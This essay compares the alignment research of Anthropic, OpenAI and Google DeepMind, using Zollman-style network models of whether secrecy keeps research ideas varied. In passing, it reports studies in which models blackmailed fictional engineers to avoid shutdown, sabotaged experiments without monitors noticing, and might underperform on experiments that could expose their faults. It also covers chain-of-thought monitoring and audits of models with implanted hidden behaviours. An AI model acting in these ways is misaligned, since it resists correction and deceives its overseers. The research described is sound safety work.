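# Do Separate AI Labs Produce Different Alignment Research? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Compared

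## What is being compared, and what would count as evidence?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop large AI models (Claude, the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Gemini, respectively). Each also does alignment research, which studies how to make such models pursue what people intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why this is hard by comparing it to chess, where a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People who train a model more capable than themselves have the same problem. They can reward wrong answers that look right, and the model can then learn to produce them.

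The labs define misalignment somewhat differently, so a comparison based on their own labels will partly reflect differences in terminology. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent" as misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake and set it aside, but OpenAI's definition, which extends to unintended consequences, could include it.

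The three labs compete for customers and staff, and each keeps some of its research private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why a company might withhold even its safety work. A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it may help a rival. Details of a defence can help attackers get around it. Some results also stay private because nobody wants to write the paper. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that a lab may want to hide a safety technique it finds too expensive to use.

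Withholding results could keep ideas varied, although none of these motives has that aim. Suppose one lab gets a promising early result with some method. If the lab publishes it, the other labs may drop what they were doing and follow, and if the result was a fluke, they will all be following a false lead. If the lab keeps the result private, the others continue with their own methods, perhaps for long enough to find out whether those work. Philosophers of science have produced this effect in formal models of research communities.

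Confidentiality could also make the labs' research more alike, since two labs that can't see each other's work may spend a year on the same experiment without knowing it. So it isn't obvious in advance whether confidentiality increases or reduces the differences between labs.

### Four lines of research

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. It may reveal faults that tests of the model's behaviour have missed. Researchers hope to learn whether a model arrives at its outputs "for the right reason", in the words of Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*.

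Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measuring how far it surpasses its teacher. Picture a piano pupil with a good ear whose teacher plays wrong notes: the pupil may copy the wrong notes, or may play the piece as it ought to go. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models smarter than themselves. They score it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

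PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5.

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version that Shah and colleagues describe, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge.

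Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to detect unwanted intentions. It can reveal these intentions even when the final answers look perfect, provided that the model writes out the relevant reasoning. The monitor is usually another AI system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases, which developers can then block or review.

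The borders between these approaches are partly a matter of judgment. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI contrast their method, weak-to-strong generalization, with scalable oversight, which they say improves human supervision. They want models to behave well even where supervision is unreliable. Anthropic lists weak-to-strong generalization as a kind of scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues discuss the same OpenAI paper under "enhancing human feedback", a heading that neither lab uses for it. How specialised a lab looks can therefore depend on how its papers are classified, even if its research is the same.

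### Three claims that are easy to run together

The idea that secrecy keeps alignment research varied contains three separate claims.

Difference: the labs' research agendas differ in substance, meaning in the problems, methods or assumptions they pursue, by more than chance would produce.

Isolation: little information about research passes between the labs.

Causation: the agendas differ because the information does not pass.

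One can look for differences between the labs' research by reading what they publish, and for isolation by checking what they withhold and how often their researchers work together. The causal claim is that their research would have ended up more alike if they had shared everything. This is harder to test because they did not share everything.

Labs can be isolated from each other and produce different research without the isolation causing the difference. Two restaurants might guard their recipes and have different menus because one chef trained in Naples and the other in Lyon. If they swapped recipe books, they would go on cooking much as before. Similarly, one lab's research director might think debate between models is the best hope while another's thinks the same of interpretability, even though each has read the other's published arguments. Seeing the other lab's confidential files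 would add detail but might change neither director's mind.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses a formal model to show that a division of labour among scientists can last either because information is limited or because the scientists hold extreme beliefs. An outsider who sees only that the labs work on different things cannot tell which is the cause.

The difference in research might also cause the secrecy, since labs with different interests have less to tell each other. Or commercial rivalry might produce both, with neither causing the other.

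Four rival explanations need ruling out, or at least weighing, before isolation gets the credit:

- Leadership bets: those who direct a lab's research may favour one approach on their own judgement of its promise.
- Commercial incentives: safety work can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful, as Delaney and colleagues point out, and what pays best may differ from company to company.
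- Resources: a large organisation can afford lines of work that a small one must skip, and the count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is 969 papers on generative AI for Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google included), against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.
- Chance in hiring: in a small team one persuasive recruit can start a whole line of research, and a different recruit would have started a different one.

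Any of these could make the labs look different even if they shared every result. They can also combine with isolation. For example, a director's bet might survive for years only because the lab never sees a rival's contrary results, in which case both the bet and the secrecy would be causes of the difference.

### What a good comparison needs

A difference between labs means little unless we know how much they would differ if they all followed the same policy. Delaney and colleagues found only 80 relevant papers from the three companies over 31 months, to be sorted into 11 categories, so chance can easily produce gaps that look like differences in strategy. Suppose two labs each publish 25 papers under an identical policy, and each paper has a one-in-five chance of being about interpretability. Each lab should produce about five interpretability papers, but in more than a third of such pairs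 the two counts will differ by three or more, such as seven against four. Gaps due to chance are larger among real papers, because one project often yields several. One workable baseline is to shuffle the papers among the labs at random many times and see how often the shuffled labs differ as much as the real ones.

Isolation also has to vary over time, because otherwise its effect can't be separated from a lab's other permanent differences. For example, the *Financial Times* reported stricter vetting of research papers at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). If confidentiality drives divergence, DeepMind's research should drift away from that of the other two labs faster after such a change than before it, with some delay because projects take time. Even a clear break in the trend would leave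 the cause uncertain, because a lab seldom changes one thing at a time. The tighter rules coincided with a worse balance of researchers joining and leaving, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Variation between topics is probably more useful. Researchers from all three labs signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues on monitoring chains of thought, so the labs clearly talk to each other about that subject. They guard their work on other subjects. If isolation makes the labs' research differ, it should differ more on guarded subjects than on open ones. This comparison holds the companies, their owners and their budgets constant. But labs do not choose at random what to guard. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish and some research on resisting attacks safer to keep private. Open and guarded topics may therefore differ in commercial value or danger, and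 either could affect how much the labs' work on them diverges.

Confidentiality also hides some of the research that needs to be compared, and this problem has no neat fix. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the leaders of a Google DeepMind safety team write that most of their effort on amplified oversight goes into debate experiments they have not yet published. Counting the team's papers would therefore underestimate debate's share of its work. This bias is worst where labs are most isolated. Three labs doing much the same work could look quite different from outside only because each had published a different part of it.

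### Three related cases

Three labs are too few for even a perfect match between two rankings to be statistically significant. If the labs were ranked from most open to most closed, and again from most typical research to most distinctive, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six, because three labs can be ordered in six ways. The usual threshold for significance is one in twenty.

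The three labs are not independent cases either. Researchers move between them, and members of Anthropic's founding team had earlier led the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model. According to Delaney and colleagues, reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three companies. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023, so comparing DeepMind before and after the merger partly means comparing two organisations.

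Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton warned that tribes with the same custom might have taken it from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) illustrates the problem with the finding that countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes. Northern Europe has many of both, and each additional Nordic country in the sample adds little independent evidence.

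Agreement between two labs is weak evidence that they communicate today, because both may have inherited the idea from the same people. Differences are also hard to interpret when a research group moves from one lab to another. The first lab loses a line of work and the second gains it, so a table comparing the three labs will show two changes that had one cause. Tracking particular lines of research year by year gives more than three observations, but they are not fully independent, because they come from the same three companies and often the same people.

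## Why might less communication between research groups keep more ideas alive?

The idea that scientists can share too much comes from computer simulations of research communities. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to science. He found that a group of simulated researchers was more likely to settle on the better of two methods if each saw fewer of the others' results.

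### How the model works

The researchers choose between an old method and a new one. Everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time. The new method is either slightly better or slightly worse (a success rate of 0.501 or 0.499 in the standard version), and nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is the better one. Every round then goes as follows:

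1. Each researcher works on whichever method looks better to them, which means the new one if their belief is above 0.5 and the old one otherwise.
2. They run a batch of trials, usually 1,000, and count the successes.
3. They look at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

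Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it. If they all wrongly give it up, no more evidence arrives and nobody discovers the mistake.

Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers, whose initial beliefs that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two researchers try it. The treatment really is better, but both of them get a discouraging result, of a kind that turns up 40% of the time if the treatment is better and 60% of the time if it is worse. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

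new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if better) / (chance of the result if worse)

Each discouraging result therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, about 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a belief of about 0.56, so she would carry on if that were her only evidence. Her colleague's result lowers them again to 0.86, a belief of 0.46, and she gives up. Everyone else gives up too, and they permanently lose a better treatment. The chance that both experiments mislead in this way is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

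If she had not heard about her colleague's result, she would have run another round of experiments and might have found the error.

### Rings and complete networks

In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone sees all the results. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times at several group sizes. Researchers in the ring found the better method more often at every size, though those in the complete network were much faster. With ten researchers, the success rate was roughly 97% for a ring and 89% for a complete network.

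He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with fewer links were generally more accurate but slower. In four of the five most accurate six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

Sparse networks can keep more ideas alive because a run of bad luck reaches fewer people. After disappointing results for the new method, about four times as many people switched methods in the complete six-person network as in the most accurate one. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely in the complete network to abandon it in the next round. Good news also reaches fewer people, which is why sparse networks are slow.

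This benefit depends on results eventually reaching every group. A researcher in a ring who sticks with the better method convinces two neighbours, who convince theirs. Zollman recommends limiting information only as long as the network stays connected. If three labs never learned anything from each other, one might keep a good idea alive, but the other two would never benefit.

### An example with three labs

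A simpler calculation gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time. Each of three labs tries it ten times, and drops it if fewer than half of the trials succeed. The chance that one lab drops it is the binomial probability of four or fewer successes:

P(drop) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k), for k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.166

If the labs share nothing, the chance that all three drop the method is 0.166³, or about 0.5%. If they pool their results, they have 30 trials between them and all reach the same verdict. The chance of fewer than 15 successes in 30 is 0.097, so they all drop the method almost 10% of the time, about twenty times as often as when they share nothing.

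Each isolated lab is more likely to drop the good method, however. It does so 17% of the time, compared with 10% for a lab with pooled results, and in 42% of cases at least one of the three isolated labs drops it. On average, 2.5 of the three labs keep the method if they are isolated, and 2.7 keep it if they pool results. Pooling results is therefore better if the aim is for as many labs as possible to use a good method now. Isolation is better only if the aim is for at least one lab to keep the method, and that lab can later persuade the others.

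Isolation also keeps bad methods alive. If the method works only 40% of the time, there is a 75% chance that at least one of three isolated labs keeps it, but only an 18% chance that the pooled labs do. So some of the variety between isolated labs will come from ideas that one of them should have abandoned.

### Strong beliefs do the same job

Firm initial beliefs, like secrecy, can stop researchers from giving up on a method too soon. In a later version of the model, where researchers know neither method's success rate, Zollman varied how firmly they held their initial beliefs. Each belief works like a tally of imagined past successes and failures, to which the researcher adds real results. If the tally starts with a successes and b failures, the estimated success rate is a/(a + b). After s successes in n real trials, it becomes (a + s)/(a + b + n).

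Two research directors might both think that a method works 60% of the time, one from a tally of 6 successes and 4 failures and the other from a tally of 60 and 40. Neither hides anything from the other, and both then see the same 10 new trials, in which the method succeeds only 3 times. The first director's estimate falls to 9/20, or 45%, so she drops the method if her threshold is one half. The second director's estimate falls to 63/110, or 57%, so he carries on.

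Zollman tried this with groups of seven. When the researchers' initial tallies were small, the ring was the most accurate network, as before. When the tallies could run to thousands, the order reversed and the complete network was the most accurate. With such firm beliefs, the researchers no longer gave up too early, so seeing fewer of each other's results didn't help. The ring did worse because information arrived too slowly to change anyone's mind, and many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. In between, with tallies of up to about 3,000, the type of network hardly mattered.

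Either limited information or strong beliefs can keep a group using several methods long enough to test them, but the two together can prevent the group from ever agreeing on the truth. Zollman concluded that science needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. In the early twentieth century, doctors took seriously the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that does not show them well. Most researchers dropped the idea until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, work that won them a Nobel prize. If fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more researchers had been stubborn, the bacterial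 theory might have been accepted sooner. Zollman suggests that if researchers had been both stubborn and badly informed, they might still disagree about it.

In AI labs, confidentiality is the obvious limit on information, and leaders' decisions to fund particular approaches reflect strong beliefs. A director who has worked on one approach for ten years may need a great deal of contrary evidence before moving people off it. Labs could easily have both secrecy and strong beliefs, and if they do, the simulations suggest that they should share more. Their directors' convictions already stop them from dropping ideas too quickly, so secrecy only delays the evidence that would lead them to abandon a mistaken approach.

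The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists inertia and garbled messages, along with sparse networks, as ways to keep a group's ideas varied. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared network density with four other factors: community size, the strength of initial beliefs, the way people learn, and weak ties. They found that reducing contact is only one possible way to make a group more accurate, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

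### When the effect disappears

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the ranking of the networks stayed the same however far apart the two methods were. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears.

In Zollman's simulations, the new method succeeded with probability 0.501, compared with 0.5 for the old one. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, with ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, raising the new method's probability to 0.51 cut the ring network's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 0.525 and above, the ring had no advantage because both networks almost always found the better method.

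Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 0.501, the complete network got the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. The ring's advantage grew with smaller batches of trials, since short runs of results are more often misleading.

Less communication helps when the methods are hard to tell apart, the groups are few and each round brings little data. Outside those conditions, it slows everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the ring in this version of the model, but they saw no difference for most settings. In his later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters only for difficult problems. He adds that experiments with people have sometimes found a benefit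 from limiting information.

The same is true of the three-lab example. The method's success rate is ten percentage points above the threshold, a large gap, so isolation matters only because each lab runs so few trials. If the method worked 80% of the time, labs that pooled 30 trials would all drop it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, so isolating them would have almost no benefit.

Alignment research could be hard enough to fall within the range where isolation helps. Three labs is a small number, and experiments on large models are expensive, so a lab may try a method only a few times before deciding whether to continue. It's often unclear which of two approaches is more promising. However, nobody has measured the equivalent of a success rate for whole approaches such as interpretability or debate.

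Even within that range, there are better remedies than secrecy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it, and suggest that researchers could instead require more evidence before they reject a method. Suppose the three labs in the example pool their 30 trials but drop the method only if fewer than 12 succeed, rather than fewer than 15. The chance of losing a method that works 60% of the time falls from almost 10% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% chance if the labs are isolated. The chance of keeping a method that works only 40% of the time rises to 57%, which is still below the 75% chance that at least one of three isolated labs would keep it.

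Another remedy is for researchers to keep exploring methods they think are worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled this by giving each researcher a fixed chance of trying the less promising method in each round. In Rosenstock and colleagues' re-run with eight researchers, the ring did better when that chance was 5%, and the complete network did better when it was 35%. The difference between the networks shrank when the better method became easier to recognise.

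This result is directly relevant to the three labs, because none of them puts all its researchers on one method. A lab that funds several lines of work is already exploring, and it can learn from the others' results without abandoning its own minority projects. But each lab might prefer to leave the unpromising approaches to its rivals, since exploring them uses a lab's own resources while everyone benefits. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, which individuals tend to supply too little of.

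### Sharing results without sharing verdicts

In Zollman's simulations, people exchange results, and anyone who sees a result knows how to weigh it. Real labs can be more selective about what they share. A lab might publish detailed advice on using a method without saying whether it still thinks the method is worth using.

In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) built a model that separates these two kinds of message. Each simulated researcher holds two rival theories at once, with a set of predictions for each and a weight for how much they favour one over the other. Researchers can share their predictions, their weights, both or neither.

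The rival theories are simplified versions of two eighteenth-century accounts of burning. In one, burning objects lose mass by releasing a substance called phlogiston, while in the other they gain mass by taking up oxygen. Both theories predict the same uptake of gas, so measuring the gas alone does little to show which is right.

In one experiment, eight researchers observed only the gas and eight observed only the change in mass. The mass readings supported oxygen. When the two groups shared their predictions but not how much they favoured each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. They were in contact throughout, although each group gave the other's messages only 5% of the total influence. When they also shared how much they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

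Another simulation started with 24 researchers who all saw evidence for phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to support oxygen, but only four researchers could see this clearly, while the other twenty received very weak evidence of the change. The twenty moved almost completely to oxygen if the researchers shared their weights, but otherwise they had not reached that point when the simulation ended, 520 rounds after the change. Compared with sharing nothing, sharing only predictions made the twenty slightly better at predicting but slower to change theory.

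Labs that read each other's papers can still be isolated from each other's judgments about which approaches are promising. Suppose a lab publishes a paper on how to make an interpretability tool more accurate while quietly moving half its interpretability staff to other work. Readers at other labs learn how to use the tool better, but not that the people who know it best have lost confidence in it. The labs could share hundreds of papers like this and still favour different approaches.

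The simulations by Hallgren and colleagues can't show whether limited communication saves good ideas, because the simulated researchers never choose what to investigate. Both theories stay available throughout, so the researchers can't lose one by neglecting it. The simulations do separate two things that a count of publications would combine.

In the reverse situation, people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them, which can lead everyone to make the same choice. Economists call this an information cascade, and Zollman explains it with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the first person announced red. That person must have drawn at least two reds, so between you there are at least three reds and at most three blues. Once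 two more people have also said red, you say red too, and so does everyone after you. The later announcements add almost no information about the bag, because those people would have said red whatever they drew.

AI labs can often see which approaches their rivals are hiring for, even when they can't see the results. If two labs expand the same kind of research, a third might reasonably assume that they have found something promising and do the same. Secrecy about results would then make the three labs more alike, so whether confidentiality keeps ideas alive depends on which information it hides.

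### How the labs differ from the simulations

Zollman's main comparison, between rings and complete networks, cannot be made with only three labs, because in a ring of three each lab is already connected to both of the others. The only sparser network that still connects all three is a line, in which one lab exchanges results with the other two, but those two do not exchange results directly. The simulations include groups of three, but the striking contrast between rings and complete networks comes from larger groups.

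One could instead treat each researcher as a point in the network. This gives hundreds of points, clustered by lab, because people talk constantly within a lab and much less between labs. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) includes a "clumpy" network of this kind, with two fully connected groups joined by a single link. A misleading result can spread through a whole group before anyone outside hears of it, so a lab with 100 alignment researchers may not provide 100 independent chances of keeping an idea alive.

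Pressure to agree with colleagues could reduce the number of ideas further. Weatherall and O'Connor rewarded simulated researchers for doing the same as their neighbours, and found that this generally made groups less likely to reach an accurate consensus. In some networks the researchers became permanently divided. Employees of one company may feel this pressure more than academics do, since they share managers and a budget.

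In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) suggest that a clumpy network of semi-isolated groups could maintain variety while still spreading good solutions. This is probably the closest theoretical match to three labs that publish some of their work. It would support partial openness, but it doesn't establish how much information the groups should share.

The biggest mismatch between Zollman's model and alignment research is that alignment research has no agreed measure of success. In the model, everyone counts successes in the same way, so enough shared evidence will lead researchers to agree unless their beliefs are extremely strong. The performance gap recovered gives a score for weak-to-strong generalization, but there's no common scale for comparing that score with progress in interpretability. Two labs could read the same paper and disagree about whether the method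 worked, and they might keep disagreeing even if they disclosed everything and their directors were open-minded.

The simulated researchers also report every result honestly. A company chooses what to publish, and may publish its successes more readily than its failures. The other labs would then see a biased sample. Pooling small samples brings the estimate closer to the truth when results are reported honestly, but can make everyone overconfident when labs share only selected successes.

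### What each explanation predicts

Limited information and leadership bets make different predictions about what happens when information or people move:

| What to observe | If limited information keeps the labs apart | If leadership bets keep them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A lab publishes results that it had kept private | The other labs change direction, after a delay for projects in progress | The other labs discuss the results and mostly carry on |
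| Guarded and open topics | The labs differ more on guarded topics | The labs differ wherever their leaders disagree, including on open topics |
| A research leader moves to a rival | The old lab continues the work, and the two labs become more alike | The old lab cuts the work back, and the new lab takes it up |
| The reasons that labs give for their choices | They rely on different evidence | They cite the same evidence and judge it differently |
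| Several years of shared contrary results | The difference disappears early | The difference disappears late, or when the leader changes |

If both explanations hold, neither publishing a single result nor replacing a single leader who cannot see the other labs' evidence should change much. The labs might converge only after both kinds of change.

The row on publication needs some care, because a lab that changes direction may be following fashion or commercial demand. The evidence would be more convincing if the other labs moved towards a method after good results and away from it after bad ones. Hallgren and colleagues' work suggests that a lab should also influence its rivals more by openly saying it has given up on an approach than by publishing another technical paper about how to use it. If rivals ignore even a clear, well-explained verdict, they probably don't lack information, though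 they may be using a different measure of success.

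## What does each lab say its alignment research is for?

Anthropic has explained the purpose of its alignment research in a strategy essay, a list of open problems, goals with target dates and a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. Google DeepMind has put most of its reasoning into one technical paper of more than 100 pages. OpenAI published little of this kind until September 2026, when its chief scientist wrote an essay on the subject.

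These documents give each lab's reasons, which may show whether the labs rely on different evidence or judge the same evidence differently.

### Anthropic: planning for alignment to be easy or impossible

Anthropic's strategy starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

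Anthropic's role differs in each scenario. If alignment is easy, its research mostly brings forward the benefits of AI. In the intermediate case, it should find safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is impossible, it should collect the evidence and warn the world. Anthropic wanted a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios, but noted that a pessimistic world may look like an optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. It therefore planned to develop ways of checking models ("alignment science") as well as ways of training them ("alignment capabilities").

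In a forum discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee said that the company had no official probabilities for the scenarios. Employees' views averaged out to a roughly equal chance of each, and there was no real evidence yet to shift them. The employee said that much of the research went into the easier scenarios, where good work might raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%. They described interpretability as a riskier bet that might help people recognise a pessimistic scenario if they were in one.

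A lab's beliefs about how likely each scenario is can determine its whole agenda. Suppose a project on oversight would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, and a project on detecting deception would raise it by 2 points in the pessimistic scenario. A director who gives each scenario a probability of one third values the oversight project at about 3.3 points and the deception project at about 0.7. A director who puts the pessimistic scenario at 90% and the intermediate one at 5% values oversight at 0.5 points and deception at 1.8. The two directors already agree about what each project would achieve, so exchanging their labs' results on oversight and deception wouldn't resolve their disagreement about which project is worth more.

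Another commenter in the same discussion objected that a company can't hedge some choices across scenarios. It has to decide whether to keep training larger models, which is fairly harmless if alignment is easy and very dangerous if it is nearly impossible. Anthropic had argued in the essay that the most serious problems may appear only in models with near-human abilities, so safety researchers need access to such models. The commenter replied that this was a reason to stop and work out how existing models had acquired their abilities before training bigger ones.

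Anthropic's January 2025 list of recommended research directions is narrower and more technical. In it, Anthropic describes three grounds for trusting a model: it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, it is sufficiently aligned, or the safeguards around it would stop it if it tried. At the time, the company was relying mainly on the first, which it expected to stop working as models improved.

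Much of Anthropic's recent output is about how to tell whether a model is aligned. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists several projects on auditing, in which people or AI agents search a model for hidden faults. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective to practise auditing it. In October 2025, they released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. AuditBench followed in March 2026, with 56 models that each have an implanted hidden behaviour.

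Models with implanted faults are useful for testing audits because the researchers know what is wrong with them. They can count how many of the faults auditors find across the 56 models. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be fine or the audit may be poor. However, an implanted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

Anthropic researchers also study how far good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of safety training using earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

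The same concern shaped the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Claude uses the document to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains later models on both. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, but in the new one Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude.

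*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how training a model on a rigid rule can backfire. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, the model might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to check, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

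They also rank human oversight above ethics for now. Training is imperfect, so a version of Claude might have bad values without anyone realising, and people need to be able to correct it. Claude should therefore not undermine legitimate oversight, even if it is confident that doing so would be right. It may still object to an instruction or refuse to take part.

In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic retired its goal on upholding the constitution while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. Part of that goal was an extra check on whether training data agreed with the constitution, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company still promises to keep the published constitution up to date. It also aims, by January 2027, to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by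 staff or models.

### OpenAI: building an AI system to do the research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and refers readers to one researcher's personal views. The reviewers also found no named successor to Superalignment, OpenAI's former team for aligning AI more capable than people. They spent only about two hours on each entry, but they did find agendas for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

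OpenAI was still doing alignment research. Arb Research listed a selection of 13 papers and reports from OpenAI, compared with 14 from Google DeepMind and 21 from Anthropic. But outsiders lacked an explanation of how OpenAI's work fitted together. OpenAI had published general principles, such as stacking several safeguards and looking for methods that scale, but almost any alignment project would satisfy them.

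Some of OpenAI's thinking had stayed inside the company. A researcher who announced its new alignment blog in the forum post *Announcing* had found more safety research at OpenAI than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main website. The blog's opening post, *Hello World*, particularly emphasizes AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better versions of itself.

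OpenAI's chief scientist gave a much fuller account in September 2026, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper separates goal alignment from value alignment, a distinction OpenAI had already used in an October 2025 livestream. Goal alignment means that a model tries to achieve the goal people set for it. Value alignment means that it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or the situation is unfamiliar.

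For example, an AI agent asked to free up disk space might delete the user's family photos. This could count as a failure of values, because nothing in the instruction ruled it out, or as a failure to understand the goal, because the user obviously wanted to keep the photos. Pachocki accepts that the line between the two is blurry, but says he means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research.

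He describes two classes of training method, both of which OpenAI uses:

- Rewarding good behaviour: while a model learns to complete tasks, another AI usually scores its actions against a written standard. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In one incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.
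- Building on what the model has learned from text: developers train it on specially written documents, or encourage it to act like the better-behaved characters in its original training data. The risk comes later, when the model trains on very hard tasks and can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks testing whether alignment methods work is arguably more important than the methods themselves. Anthropic's auditing work suggests a similar priority, although OpenAI has focused mainly on monitoring the model's written reasoning.

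OpenAI's first aim for the next period is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while keeping people involved. Pachocki argues for combining these partly because advances in alignment have tended to come with advances in AI generally. He wants increasingly automated research to produce both. He also thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend it against dangerous AI. However, he does not claim that speeding up is right for the research community as a whole, and he writes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

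One difficulty is that people would need to trust the automated researcher before it had solved the problem of trust. A model could protect its own faults by doing slightly worse work on the experiments most likely to expose them. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that current models could sabotage machine-learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors noticing. OpenAI's plan therefore needs good monitoring first, but Pachocki says the company is becoming less able to rely on reading models' reasoning.

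OpenAI divides its alignment work between several groups. The job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to follow users' intentions and to be honest about their failures, while others at OpenAI work on value alignment. One of the team's methods is a "confession", in which a model reports any shortcomings in the answer it has just given. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up another group, apparently formed in September 2024, and gave its members other roles.

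Incidents have shaped OpenAI's priorities too. After a long-running model caused problems in internal use, OpenAI paused its deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination.

### Google DeepMind: training the model well and planning for failure

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach has two lines of defence. In the first, Shah and colleagues try to train a model to have the right goals. They use amplified oversight to judge its outputs, train it on those judgements, and then look for situations where it might still go wrong so they can add these to its training. They call this last step robust training.

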